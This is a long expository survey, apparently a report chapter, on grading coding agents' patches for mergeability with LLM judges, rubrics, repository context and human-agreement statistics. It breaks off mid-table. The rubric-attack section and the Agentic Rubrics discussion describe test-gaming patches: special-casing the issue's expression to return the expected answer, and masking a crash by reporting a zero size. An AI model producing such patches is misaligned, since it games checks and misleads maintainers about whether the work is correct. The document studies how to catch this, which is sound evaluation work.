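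Pairwise judges have done poorly at matching developers' real preferences about code. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared 13 judges with developers who had chosen between two model-written edits to their own files. The best judge agreed with the developer only 56% of the time, even after the researchers dropped pairs on which a judge changed its answer when they swapped the order of the edits. The task is also hard for people. On a sample of 30 edits, the majority choice of a group of human annotators matched the developer's choice 67% of the time.

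Pairwise results don't show what share of patches is good enough to merge, which is their most serious limitation as a mergeability score. If a new agent's patches beat an old agent's in 80% of comparisons, the share a maintainer would accept might have risen from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 90%. An evaluator can partly fix this by comparing each patch with the reference solution, which gives all agents a common baseline. But a patch can be worse than the reference solution and still be good enough to merge, so the win rate would understate mergeability. Pairwise judging is more useful for choosing among several patches for one issue, or for checking that a rubric ranks them sensibly.

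### One overall grade or many small questions

A pointwise judge can grade the whole patch at once or answer a series of narrower questions. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five designs on four sets of material, none of which was code: school essays, answers to biology questions, model replies to harmful requests, and records of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. The error is the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

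| Design | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric: one prompt with the whole rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items: one yes-or-no call per item, then a sum | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
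| Prompt optimisation: software (DSPy) tunes the prompt on synthetic examples | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or close to best throughout. Splitting it into sub-criteria made little difference on essays and more than doubled the error on harmful requests. The list of items helped weaker models on the biology questions, which had up to 22 things to check. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155.

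Dev and colleagues report that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This reduction reflects a better model rather than a simpler design, because the comparison is with weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and the older Prometheus, which also used a single rubric. The evidence on design comes from comparisons like those in the table, and on the biology questions the differences between designs for GPT-4.1 are within the margin of error.

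There are also reasons to doubt that the result carries over to code review. The experts gave each essay one overall score, which favours a judge that does the same. A model did the splitting, and software set the weights using synthetic examples, whereas maintainers write FrontierCode's criteria and decide which are blockers. The study left out reasoning models, which may cope differently with long lists. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more criteria make a score more accurate. An evaluator can test this with little extra work by also asking the judge for one overall verdict, accept or refuse, and checking whether that verdict or the criteria-based score better matches the maintainers' judgments.

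Separate criteria are useful mainly because they show why a patch failed, but they also let the evaluator treat some failures as fatal. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) describes a file-reading exercise from a university Java course, graded on nine steps worth one mark each. One student's first step tries to create an object from List, which Java does not allow, but human graders found the other eight steps correct and gave 8 out of 9. That may be a fair mark for a student, but the program doesn't compile, and no maintainer would merge it. The paper's grading system checks compilation separately, and in a mergeability score, failing that check would be fatal.

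### From "code is clean" to three checkable criteria

*Autorubric* (2026) describes a rubric as having two parts: criteria, which say what to evaluate, and descriptions of what each level of performance looks like. "Code is clean" has no description of either passing or failing work, so each reader has to supply one. For the kernS patch, an evaluator could replace it with these three criteria:

| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
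|---|---|---|
| The fix is general | The patch corrects the step that causes the crash | The patch adds a branch that recognises only the expression in the issue |
| The patch reuses existing code | New code calls the project's helper functions where they do the same job | New code repeats what a helper already does; the judge must name the helper |
| The patch leaves nothing behind | Every added line serves the fix or its tests | The patch contains debugging output, commented-out code or variables that nothing uses |

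Each criterion specifies what the judge should look for and the point at which the code fails. The judge must name the duplicated helper, so a person can easily check its verdict. A linter can find unused variables, so an executable check could handle that part of the third criterion. To apply the second, the judge needs information about which helpers exist, so some evaluators have an agent read the repository before it writes the rubric.

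The rewrite also narrows what the judge grades. "Clean" might have included clear names, short functions and sensible comments, none of which appear in the table. If the maintainers would object to a badly named function, the rubric needs a criterion for naming. Otherwise, leaving it out keeps the judge from penalizing the agent for something the maintainers don't care about.

A vague criterion stays vague when the judge has to answer yes or no. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Llama 2, now several generations old. The prompt named and defined a quality that a written software requirement should have, and allowed only a yes or no answer. The model's answers agreed moderately with those of human experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones.

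Criteria can apply to every task or only to one. Pathak and colleagues compared general rubrics with rubrics written for each exercise, using 230 pieces of student code, and report that language models judged the logic of the code substantially better with the specific rubrics. The first criterion in the table is specific because it refers to the expression in the issue, while the third could apply to any patch. Specific criteria take more work because someone has to write new ones for each task.

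### Google's shared rubrics

The best evidence that a shared rubric matters comes from a Google study, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). It began with 52 AI-written patches that made the failing tests pass for five bugs. For each bug, three of the researchers read the bug report and the known fix, wrote their own rubrics, and then labelled each patch valid or invalid. Agreement between them was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of the bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and what to require beyond correct behaviour. They also sometimes misread the code.

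They then labelled the patches again with a colleague's rubric. When two raters used the same rubric, Cohen's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. When one rater used two different rubrics, it was only 0.35 to 0.49, so changing the rubric altered the labels more than changing the person did. The three raters next wrote joint rubrics from a template and gave them to three new people, whose kappa was 0.66. The experiment was small, with only five bugs, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from applying different standards.

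The template has sections for the cause of the bug, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. One of the rubrics concerns a variable that the program reads before anything has set it. A valid patch must:

- set the variable;
- give it the particular value that means "unset";
- do so where the variable is declared;
- make the change in the named source file and not work around the problem in the test.

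Writing rubrics by hand for every bug would be slow, so Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted them from the bug report and the known fix. One developer then edited each draft and a second confirmed the edits. Developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, typically by about 14% of the draft's length. They deleted material from 39 drafts and added to only three. Most often they removed requirements that a correct fix did not need, such as extra tests or comments. In ten drafts they loosened requirements that only a near-copy of the known fix would have met, and in nine they corrected factual errors.

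The model then judged 115 patches for 48 bugs using the revised rubrics. Three people labelled the same patches with the same rubrics and resolved disagreements by discussion. Kappa between the model's verdicts and this consensus was 0.57 for all the patches, and 0.75 for the 81 where the three people had agreed from the start. The higher figure leaves out the hard cases, so 0.57 is the better guide to performance on a full set of patches.

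The judge mostly erred by accepting invalid patches. It accepted about 41 of the 44 valid patches but also 22 of the 71 invalid ones. The human raters had also disagreed about 14 of those 22. A patch that the judge rejects is very likely invalid, so the judge is fairly safe as a filter. It is less reliable for scoring, because an agent that produced only invalid patches of this kind would still pass about 31% of the time.

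Shi and colleagues also ran the judge with other material in place of the revised rubric:

| What the judge received | Kappa, all 115 patches | Valid patches accepted | Accepted patches that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | 0.57 | 93% | 65% |
| Unrevised draft | 0.38 | 66% | 60% |
| Unrevised draft made without the template | 0.29 | 82% | 51% |
| Known fix, no rubric | 0.39 | 84% | 56% |

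The revision helped because the judge stopped rejecting valid patches that differed from the known fix. It did not make the judge stricter with invalid patches. These percentages imply that the judge accepted about 19 invalid patches with the draft and 22 with the revised version. An unrevised draft was no better than showing the judge the known fix.

However, the comparison favours the revised rubric because the human raters used it too. If a developer deleted a requirement by mistake, the raters and the judge would both ignore it and their agreement would rise. Kappa here measures how faithfully the judge applied the rubric, not whether a maintainer who had never seen it would agree with the verdict. The study also tested whether patches were valid fixes, a narrower question than whether a maintainer would merge them, and it covered only bugs that Google's automatic checking tools had reported.

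The developers often deleted the requirement that changes be minimal, which may have gone too far. Unnecessary changes then caused nine of the 34 disagreements between the human raters and nine of the judge's 25 mistakes. The researchers propose a universal rule that any patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. That would make the verdicts more consistent, but it would also reject patches that a maintainer might happily accept, such as one that includes a small correction to a nearby comment. A rubric could instead specify which extra changes are harmless.

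### Trying to break the rubric

A rubric can look precise and still give the wrong verdict on a patch the rubric's writer did not anticipate. FrontierCode therefore requires rubric writers to attack their own rubrics before the benchmark uses them, an exercise Lu and colleagues call a hack report.

The rubric writer first acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete patch. For the kernS bug, the obvious trick is to recognise the expression in the issue and return the answer the test expects. If this patch passes, the rubric needs something like the "fix is general" criterion. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat.

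Then the author writes a correct solution that differs from the reference solution and checks that it passes. In the LOG_WARNING() task, a programmer might build the whole warning as one string and pass it to the function. This keeps every line of the warning inside LOG_WARNING(), which is the purpose of the rule, but doesn't chain the lines together as the reference solution does. A criterion that required chaining would wrongly reject it. A better wording would be "every line of the warning goes through LOG_WARNING()", which accepts both versions and still fails Claude Opus 4.8's mixed code.

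Finally, the author writes four solutions aimed at different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric separates better work from worse. FrontierCode's scoring rule makes this harder because failing any blocker gives a score of zero. In the invented kernS rubric from the previous section, the blockers carry 0.70 of the weight, so a patch can score only 0 or between 0.70 and 1. Four solutions could score 0, 33, 67 and 100% only if the non-blockers carried at least two-thirds of the weight.

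An experienced contributor reviews the result and works through revisions with the author, and then a Cognition researcher does a final review. Researchers also attempt a random sample of tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

These trials can expose a bad criterion before it affects any agent's score, and they need only a handful of patches per task. But the same person writes the rubric and most of the patches that test it, so the trials can miss a flaw that person never thought of. Adding patches from several different agents would help, especially if a second maintainer graded them without seeing the rubric. Shi and colleagues plan to have reviewers try each rubric on a varied set of patches before approving it.

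## Giving the judge the repository and its conventions

One criterion in the kernS rubric is whether new code repeats what the project's helper functions already do. A judge that is given only the issue and the diff cannot assess this, because a diff usually includes only a few unchanged lines around each change. If a patch adds a function for matching brackets, the diff looks the same whether or not another file already contains one.

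Contribution rules also differ between projects. Of the web frameworks Django and Flask, Django requires an issue number in each commit message and Flask prohibits one. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collected such rules from the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and turned 823 of them into small programs that check an agent's work. Only 12 of the 823 closely resemble a rule in another project, so a general sense of good Python is a poor guide to a particular project's rules. One agent's patch for Django passed every test but used assertTrue where Django's guidelines require assertIs. Across four models, agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. Some of these reported violations are probably errors in the checking programs, since two engineers who reviewed 150 of the programs accepted 87.2%.

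Programs can check those 823 rules without a judge. But Dang and colleagues selected them from 1,759 rules, and the ones they dropped included subjective and advisory rules, which a judge would have to handle. A model may have learned some of Django's rules during training, but not those of a company's private code.

Some judgements need only the diff. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), engineers labelled 1,505 code review comments by how much a reviewer must see to make them. The diff was enough for 754, while 518 needed the whole file and 233 needed the wider repository or the pull request's description. Models had drafted 1,114 of the comments, so these shares partly reflect the kinds of comments models tend to produce.

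### Five ways to supply the missing knowledge

| Source | What it can tell the judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written contributor guidelines | The rules that the project states | Leave out conventions that nobody wrote down |
| Surrounding files | How nearby code works and which helpers it uses | The relevant helper may be somewhere else |
| Past review comments | What maintainers object to in practice | May concern different code or an abandoned rule |
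| Tools for searching the repository | Potentially anything in the code | The judge may not look in the right place, and every patch needs a new search |
| A rubric by an agent that has explored the repository | Facts relevant to the task, found once and reused for every patch | The agent cannot foresee everything a patch might do |

Written guidelines are the easiest to supply, but unwritten conventions take more work to find. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that looks for both. In Jinja, a library for filling in text templates, several functions that reduce a list to one value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. RepoNorm starts with the hypothesis that all such functions do this. It then finds that sum returns zero and join returns an empty string, and narrows the rule to functions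 that pick an element from the list, such as first and max. A judge applying the original rule would reject good code.

In a sample of the norms that RepoNorm extracted, 86% were correct. That accuracy may be good enough for advising a coding agent, which is how He and colleagues used the norms. Using them as blockers is risky, because a single false norm would make the judge reject every good patch that violated it.

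Past reviews can supply rules or examples. Dang and colleagues describe SWE-SHIELD, a benchmark that draws 1,787 rules from earlier code reviews and has a model judge apply them. *LAURA* (2025) describes a system that shows a model similar past reviews, related code and general guidance before it writes a review. Removing any of the three made the reviews worse, but removing the past reviews did the least harm. Without the guidance, the model sometimes commented on the old example instead of the new diff.

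A searching judge works in a loop. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), software prepares a copy of the repository with the pull request applied, then gives the model the diff and a set of tools. The model requests a search or a file and the software returns the result, repeating until the model gives its answer. The model has no editing tools, and its instructions limit it to problems that the pull request introduces or exposes. A mergeability judge needs a similar limit, or it may penalise a patch for existing faults in the surrounding code.

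A model with access to the repository may not use it. Dang and colleagues told coding agents where to find the contributor documents and asked them to look there first, but the agents searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. An evaluator who lets a judge search the repository should therefore record which files the judge opened before giving its verdict.

### Experiments that add or remove context

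*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest gain from surrounding code. In the study, DeepSeek-V3 listed the problems in 1,438 small changes to Go projects, and a second model revised the code according to each comment. A case counted as a success if any revision exactly matched what the developer wrote after the real review.

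With only the changed lines, the success rate was 21.83%. Adding the enclosing function and similar code from other files in the same commit raised it to 25.59%. In one case, a new function called an outdated version of an API, and the model flagged the problem only when its input included a sister function that used the newer version. The human reviewers' comments succeeded in 36.09% of cases, so the added context closed about a quarter of the gap between the model and the reviewers on this measure.

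The rate did not improve further when Sun and colleagues also added the definitions of the names in the change and the places that use them. Pooling the comments from the runs with and without context raised the rate to 28.00%, which suggests that the extra code made the model miss some problems it would otherwise have caught. The pooled list is also longer, at 7.2 comments per case, so it has more chances to succeed.

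In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models reviewed 100 pull requests, first from the diff and a short summary, then with related code added, and then with outlines of the tests as well. All eight scored lower with the most context than with the least. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a score that rewards finding the problems human reviewers raised and penalises invented ones. Kumar describes a steady decline, but two Mistral models recovered slightly at the last step. The fullest prompts had about 2,500 tokens (word fragments), only 500 more than the shortest, which is enough for a few dozen extra lines of code. The experiment shows that small excerpts can distract a model, but it is weak evidence about the effect of access to a whole repository.

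Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect when they gave five models the three pieces of code that a text-comparison model rated closest in meaning to the change. A combined measure of how many known problems each model found and how many of its comments were right changed by less than one percentage point for every model, and fell slightly for four of them. On MathlibPR, a benchmark of pull requests to a library of formal mathematics, added context also helped little.

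Letting the models search had a much larger effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in the coding agent Claude Code, the share of its comments that matched a known problem rose from 8.7% to 39.9%. But it made far fewer comments, and the share of known problems it found fell from 43% to under 15%. GPT-5.2 also found far fewer known problems, and the share of its comments that matched one rose only a little.

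These experiments all measure open-ended reviewing, in which the model decides what to mention. A rubric judge has to answer every question on its list, so it cannot skip a criterion, and distractions may do less harm. The experiments do not measure whether more context makes verdicts on readability or design more accurate.

### Agentic Rubrics

A rubric can carry knowledge of the repository to a judge that never sees it. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested this approach at Scale AI, the company behind SWE Atlas. In the first stage, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the issue, explores the repository and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). In the second stage, GPT-5 receives the issue, a patch and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met or unmet without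 running any code. The criteria fall under four axes:

- File change: the patch edits the right places and no more than it needs to.
- Spec alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things wholesale or add needless dependencies.
- Runtime: as far as a reader can tell, the code will behave as intended.

The rubric has no separate axis for readability or design, so it covers them only if the agent includes them under one of these headings.

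The researchers used the scores to choose among patches. Two open models each wrote 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and each selection method picked one patch per task. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
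| A model judges each patch from the issue and diff | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| An agent writes tests and runs them | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| An agent writes its own fix, and a model scores similarity to it | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics beat the plain judge by 3.5 and 4.0 points. To test how much of this gain came from the repository, Raghavendra and colleagues had the same model write rubrics from the issue alone. Scores fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, erasing the gain, but by only 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder, leaving most of it. The scores have standard errors of about 2.2 points, so the smaller drop could easily be due to chance, and the larger one is only modest evidence that the repository helped.

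The criteria changed more visibly. For a task in the documentation tool Sphinx, the rubric written without access to the repository referred to whichever file generates the HTML, while the rubric written with access named the class KeyboardTransform in transforms.py. The second rubric is much easier to grade against, but a grader following it would reject a valid fix made elsewhere.

Rubrics can also catch faults that tests miss. In a task from the plotting library matplotlib, saving a figure with a small inset plot caused a crash. One patch stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. The patch passed the tests, but it made matplotlib ignore the inset when laying out the saved figure, and it failed a rubric criterion about preserving the inset's position and size. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 reviewed the rubric's objections to patches that passed the tests but scored below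 0.7. It classed 54% of the objections as useful, and the other 46% included demands for one particular fix. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was assessing its own verdicts.

### Repository-Grounded Rubrics

Choosing the best of 16 patches requires only a ranking within one task. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted the method at the software company Faros AI to measure how much of a task a patch completes. Their score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets:

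S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. An invented rubric for the kernS bug might give this result:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the step that causes the crash | 3 | Yes |
| Leaves results for other expressions unchanged | 3 | Yes |
| Handles nested brackets | 2 | No |
| Adds a test for the crash | 1 | Yes |

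The score is (3 + 3 + 1) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 7/9, or about 0.78. It is not the probability that the patch passes the tests or that a maintainer accepts it. The formula also has no blockers, so a patch that met every criterion except the first would score 6/9, or about 0.67, without fixing the bug. Under FrontierCode's rule, that patch would score zero if the first criterion were a blocker.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the rubric from a copy of the repository with its history removed, so that it cannot look up the real fix. The only information it is given about the reference solution is the number of lines changed, L. The target is about 8 + L/12 criteria, with a maximum of 60, so a 36-line fix would get 11. GPT-5.4 then grades each patch from the issue and the diff, without access to the criteria's weights.

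Gerek and colleagues checked the scores on 7,291 patches that 15 systems submitted for SWE-bench Verified. They computed an AUROC for each of the 400 tasks, out of 500, that had both passing and failing patches, to measure how well the scores separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed. The average was 0.826, or 0.838 on tasks not used to tune the prompt for writing rubrics. The scores ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of the 400 tasks and did no better than chance on 9%.

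Raghavendra and colleagues report a higher AUROC, 0.886, but they pooled patches from different tasks. A judge can raise a pooled AUROC partly by scoring patches for easy tasks above patches for hard ones, which doesn't help anyone compare two patches for the same issue.

Gerek and colleagues ranked the 15 systems by the average score of their failing patches alone, and again by the share of tasks they resolved. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.968, so systems that solved more tasks also tended to get higher scores on the tasks they failed.

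One explanation is that stronger systems' failed patches are closer to correct, and the test records partly support this. The share of failures that passed at least some of the tests for the fix rose from 3.8% for the weakest system to 29.8% for the strongest. But the correlation was also 0.968 among patches that passed none of those tests, and the records can't show which of those patches were closer to correct. Stronger systems may instead write wrong code that looks more convincing.

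This matters most for strong agents. Passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest system, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest, which used Claude Opus 4.5.

A rubric cost a median of $0.25, and grading a patch cost about half a cent. At those rates, rubrics for 500 tasks would cost around $125, and grading another agent's 500 patches would add less than $3. Reusing the rubrics also makes scores more consistent. Regrading a patch typically moved its score by about 0.02 with the same rubric and about 0.11 with a newly written one.

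### Where the rubric and the tests disagree

Gerek and colleagues examined four disagreements in detail and found a different fault in each. In one Django task, a date with an enormous year caused a crash. Nine of the 15 systems submitted a patch that sent the error to the existing code for invalid dates. All nine patches scored 1.0 on the rubric but failed the test because it expected the exact text "0-0-0". The issue never mentions that text, so the rubric was fairer than the test in this case.

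In a second Django task, a patch passed the tests but broke a feature that lets programmers choose how to sort grouped results. It scored 0.083, against 0.958 for the reference solution. The rubric caught a real fault that the tests missed, but much of the penalty was undeserved. Two criteria required the same mechanism as the reference solution, and the judge marked three others as unmet although the patch arguably met them.

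The third case shows an error that was missed because the code wasn't run. A patch for the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though it contained a stray line that prevented the program from loading. None of the criteria covered whether the code was valid Python. A syntax check, which an evaluator could easily add, would have caught the error immediately.

In the last case, the task was to change Django's default permissions for uploaded files, which takes one line in a settings file. Twelve systems made that change. Four criteria depended on it alone, including one about whether Django's file storage code would apply the new default. The judge marked all four as met for five of the patches and all four as unmet for the other seven. Gerek and colleagues treat this as a misreading of the patch. A likely contributing cause is that the diff did not include the storage code, so the judge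 had to guess how that code would use the setting. The agent that wrote the rubric had been able to read the code, but it gave the judge only the criterion. Attaching the relevant lines to each criterion might prevent such errors at little extra cost.

### Conventions and design remain untested

Both rubric studies check the judge against test results. A high AUROC shows that the scores help predict whether code works, but not whether the judge can tell a working patch that follows the project's conventions from one that doesn't. The integrity axis, which covers some of what maintainers care about beyond behaviour, had an AUROC of only 0.583 in the Faros study. The integrity criteria may be poor, or they may correctly measure something that the tests don't cover.

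Gerek and colleagues' prompt tuning probably pushed the rubrics further away from conventions. They used software that tries variations of the prompt and keeps those whose rubrics agree best with the tests. Under its scoring rule, a patch that passes the tests should meet every criterion, and a patch that fails them should miss at least one. If a patch passes the tests but duplicates a helper, a criterion that catches the duplication lowers the prompt's score, even if every maintainer would agree with that criterion.

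The final prompt also caps criteria about tests, documentation and changelogs (a project's list of changes for its users) at the lowest weight, and discourages criteria that require a specific function. These instructions protect valid solutions that differ from the reference. But Jinja's guidelines require a changelog entry with every code change, and He and colleagues describe a patch that passed all 171 behaviour checks but had no changelog entry. In a rubric with a total weight of 9, that omission would lower the score by at most 0.11. The rubric might also leave out a criterion that requires a particular existing helper.

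One result may show the consequences. The reference solutions, which maintainers had merged, averaged 0.814, slightly below the 0.836 for agents' patches that passed the tests. METR's maintainers, by contrast, clearly preferred merged human patches to agents' test-passing ones. The two averages are only roughly comparable, because the reference solutions cover all 500 tasks while the passing patches come disproportionately from easy ones. Still, a score that tracked maintainers' standards would probably favour the merged code.

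A more direct experiment would start with patches that follow a project's conventions and make a copy of each that breaks one convention without changing what the code does. For example, the copy might duplicate a helper's code instead of calling the helper. A judge would grade both versions from the diff alone, then with the guidelines, with search tools and with a repository-based rubric. The experiment would measure how often the judge fails only the altered copy on the relevant criterion. The programs that Dang and colleagues wrote could confirm violations of many written rules, but maintainers would have to supply the labels for design and unwritten conventions.

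## Checking the judge against human developers

A judge whose scores predict test results may still pass code that maintainers would refuse. The direct way to find out is to have developers and the judge grade the same patches. The evaluator first freezes the judge configuration and then takes four steps:

1. Sample patches from several agents, leaving out any that helped in writing the rubric or the prompt.
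2. Have at least two developers, and preferably more, grade every patch separately. None of them should know who wrote a patch, what the judge decided or what the other developers decided.
3. Measure how well the developers agree with one another.
4. Measure how well the judge agrees with the developers, using the same statistic, and compare the two results.

To check a mergeability score, developers should say whether they would merge each patch. If they instead apply the judge's rubric, as in Google's study of bug fixes, the comparison measures only how faithfully the judge follows the rubric, though this can help explain a poor result.

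The third step is necessary because developers disagree. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had merged, and Google's raters had a kappa of 0.31 before they shared a rubric. A judge with a kappa of 0.4 with developers is weak if two developers reach 0.8 with each other, but about as good as a second developer if they reach only 0.4.

### Three judges that agree 90% of the time

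Suppose the developers consider 90 of 100 patches good and 10 bad, and three judges grade the same patches:

| Judge | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Misses half of the bad patches | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Is right 90% of the time on both kinds | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 0.59 |

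Both judges make ten mistakes, so they have the same raw agreement but different kappas. The first judge's kappa is 0 because its 90% agreement is what chance alone would produce.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of good and bad patches. With the same error rates, the third judge would have a kappa of 0.80 on a sample that was half good and half bad. It is therefore safer to also report the share of good patches the judge accepts (its sensitivity, or recall) and the share of bad patches it rejects (its specificity). For the third judge, both are 90% on either sample. Measuring specificity takes a fair number of bad patches. With only ten, a single mistake moves it by ten points, while 100 would bring the 95% interval to within about ten points either way.

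When the judge gives scores, unweighted kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a nine-point one. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by its square, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with two of the paper's authors on 100 code review comments, using scales from 1 to 10. Unweighted kappa was 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity. The weighted values were substantially higher, so most of the disagreements were small.

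### The second developer as a yardstick

The simplest fair test compares the judge with one developer at a time. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents write software specifications, used this method. Two reviewers separately gave 852 verdicts on whether 28 responses met their criteria. The reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of the verdicts (kappa 0.75), and a single model judgment agreed with a reviewer about as often, at 89.9% on average (kappa 0.74). Because the responses were specifications, the result may not hold for code.

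The researchers also took a majority vote of nine model judgments, and it matched the two reviewers on 95.8% of the criteria where they agreed with each other. That figure excludes the one-tenth of criteria on which the reviewers disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

Many studies compare the judge with a pooled human label, such as the majority vote or median score of several annotators. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), where coding agents build whole projects, a model judge decided whether each submission broke an explicit requirement. It matched the annotators' majority vote 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 49%, so the judge did not reach 85.2% by giving nearly every submission the same verdict. But explicit requirements are easier to apply than criteria about design.

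Pooling scores cancels out some of the quirks of individual raters, so a pooled label is easier to agree with than one person's label. A study therefore favours the judge if it compares the judge's agreement with the pooled label to the agreement between individual people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* corrects for this by holding out each rater in turn and comparing that person's scores with the median of the others. The judge and the person are then compared with almost the same pooled label.

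### Results on code

An early and much-cited comparison comes from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* They took 50 tasks from each of three datasets and had three models respond to each, drawing the models from a pool of 12. Two people scored each of the 450 responses from 1 to 5 on two qualities and then overall. The researchers averaged the two overall scores and correlated the result with the judges' scores. Two of the three tasks produced code:

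| Pearson correlation | Translating code to another language | Writing a function from a description |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Best model judge with their average | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Best text-overlap measure with their average | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Wang and colleagues describe the judges' performance on both tasks as near-human. The judge was far better than measures that count words or characters shared with a reference answer when the task was translation, but barely better when the task was writing functions, even though those measures don't take into account what the code does.

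The comparison with people favors the judge, because the judge's scores were compared with the average of two people's scores, while each person's were compared with only one other person's. If a third rater agreed with the first two as well as they agreed with each other, and all three used the scale similarly, that rater's correlation with the average would be about 0.89 for translation and 0.84 for writing functions. The judge would then fall short by 0.08 and 0.16, rather than the 0.05 and 0.11 in the table.

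Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, object that two human evaluators are too few to show that a model can safely replace them. Another limitation is the material's age. The best judges used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, and the responses came from models with at most 34 billion parameters. Many of those responses were probably obviously bad and therefore easy to score low, whereas a judge of today's agents has to tell good patches from bad ones when most look competent.

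Readability is closer to what a mergeability judge must grade, and people don't agree on it well. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* re-analyses a dataset in which nine computer science students rated 124 Java snippets from 1 to 5. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that resembles kappa but handles ordered scores and any number of raters, was 0.23. Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median, so it appeared to beat the students, but a held-out student reached 0.40. With only 124 snippets, the gap between the judge and the held-out student could be due to chance, but the data no longer show an advantage for the judge.

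Newer models did not improve on this. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.17 to 0.19, significantly below the held-out student's. Two systems that combine several judgments, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, reached 0.52 and 0.46 using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and neither was distinguishable from a student. Combining judgments may help with readability, but it did not consistently improve results on the study's other material.

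The researchers also propose a summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a typical human rater. For each item, let D be the judge's average distance from the human scores, R a random scorer's average distance from them and C the average distance between two humans. Then

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

where the weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative. Items on which people agree closely therefore count most, and those on which they agree no better than random scorers drop out.

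Suppose three people give 4, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale, and the random scorer uses all five scores equally. R is 4/3 and C is 2/3. A judge that gives 4 has a D of 1/3, and its HCA on this item is 1.5. The HCA is this high because the judge picked the middle score, which is closer on average to the three people's scores than those scores are to one another, and not because the judge outperformed anyone.

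The students disagreed so much about readability that the random scorer was nearly as close to them as they were to one another. A score of 0 on the HCA scale therefore differs little from a score of 1, so the three newer models' scores of 0.85 to 0.88 are less impressive than they look beside alphas below 0.2. The researchers conclude that the dataset cannot support a full ranking of the judges. The students may also not read code the way a maintainer does.

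### Developers' choices and the 35 mismatches

Mittal and colleagues avoided asking for ratings and used choices that developers had made while working. Besides the edits described earlier, they collected choices between two suggested completions at the cursor and between two chatbot replies about code. Three engineers also chose between the options in 30 pairs from each setting, and their majority vote serves as the human baseline:

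| Setting | Best judge, all pairs | Best judge, consistent pairs only | Engineers' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
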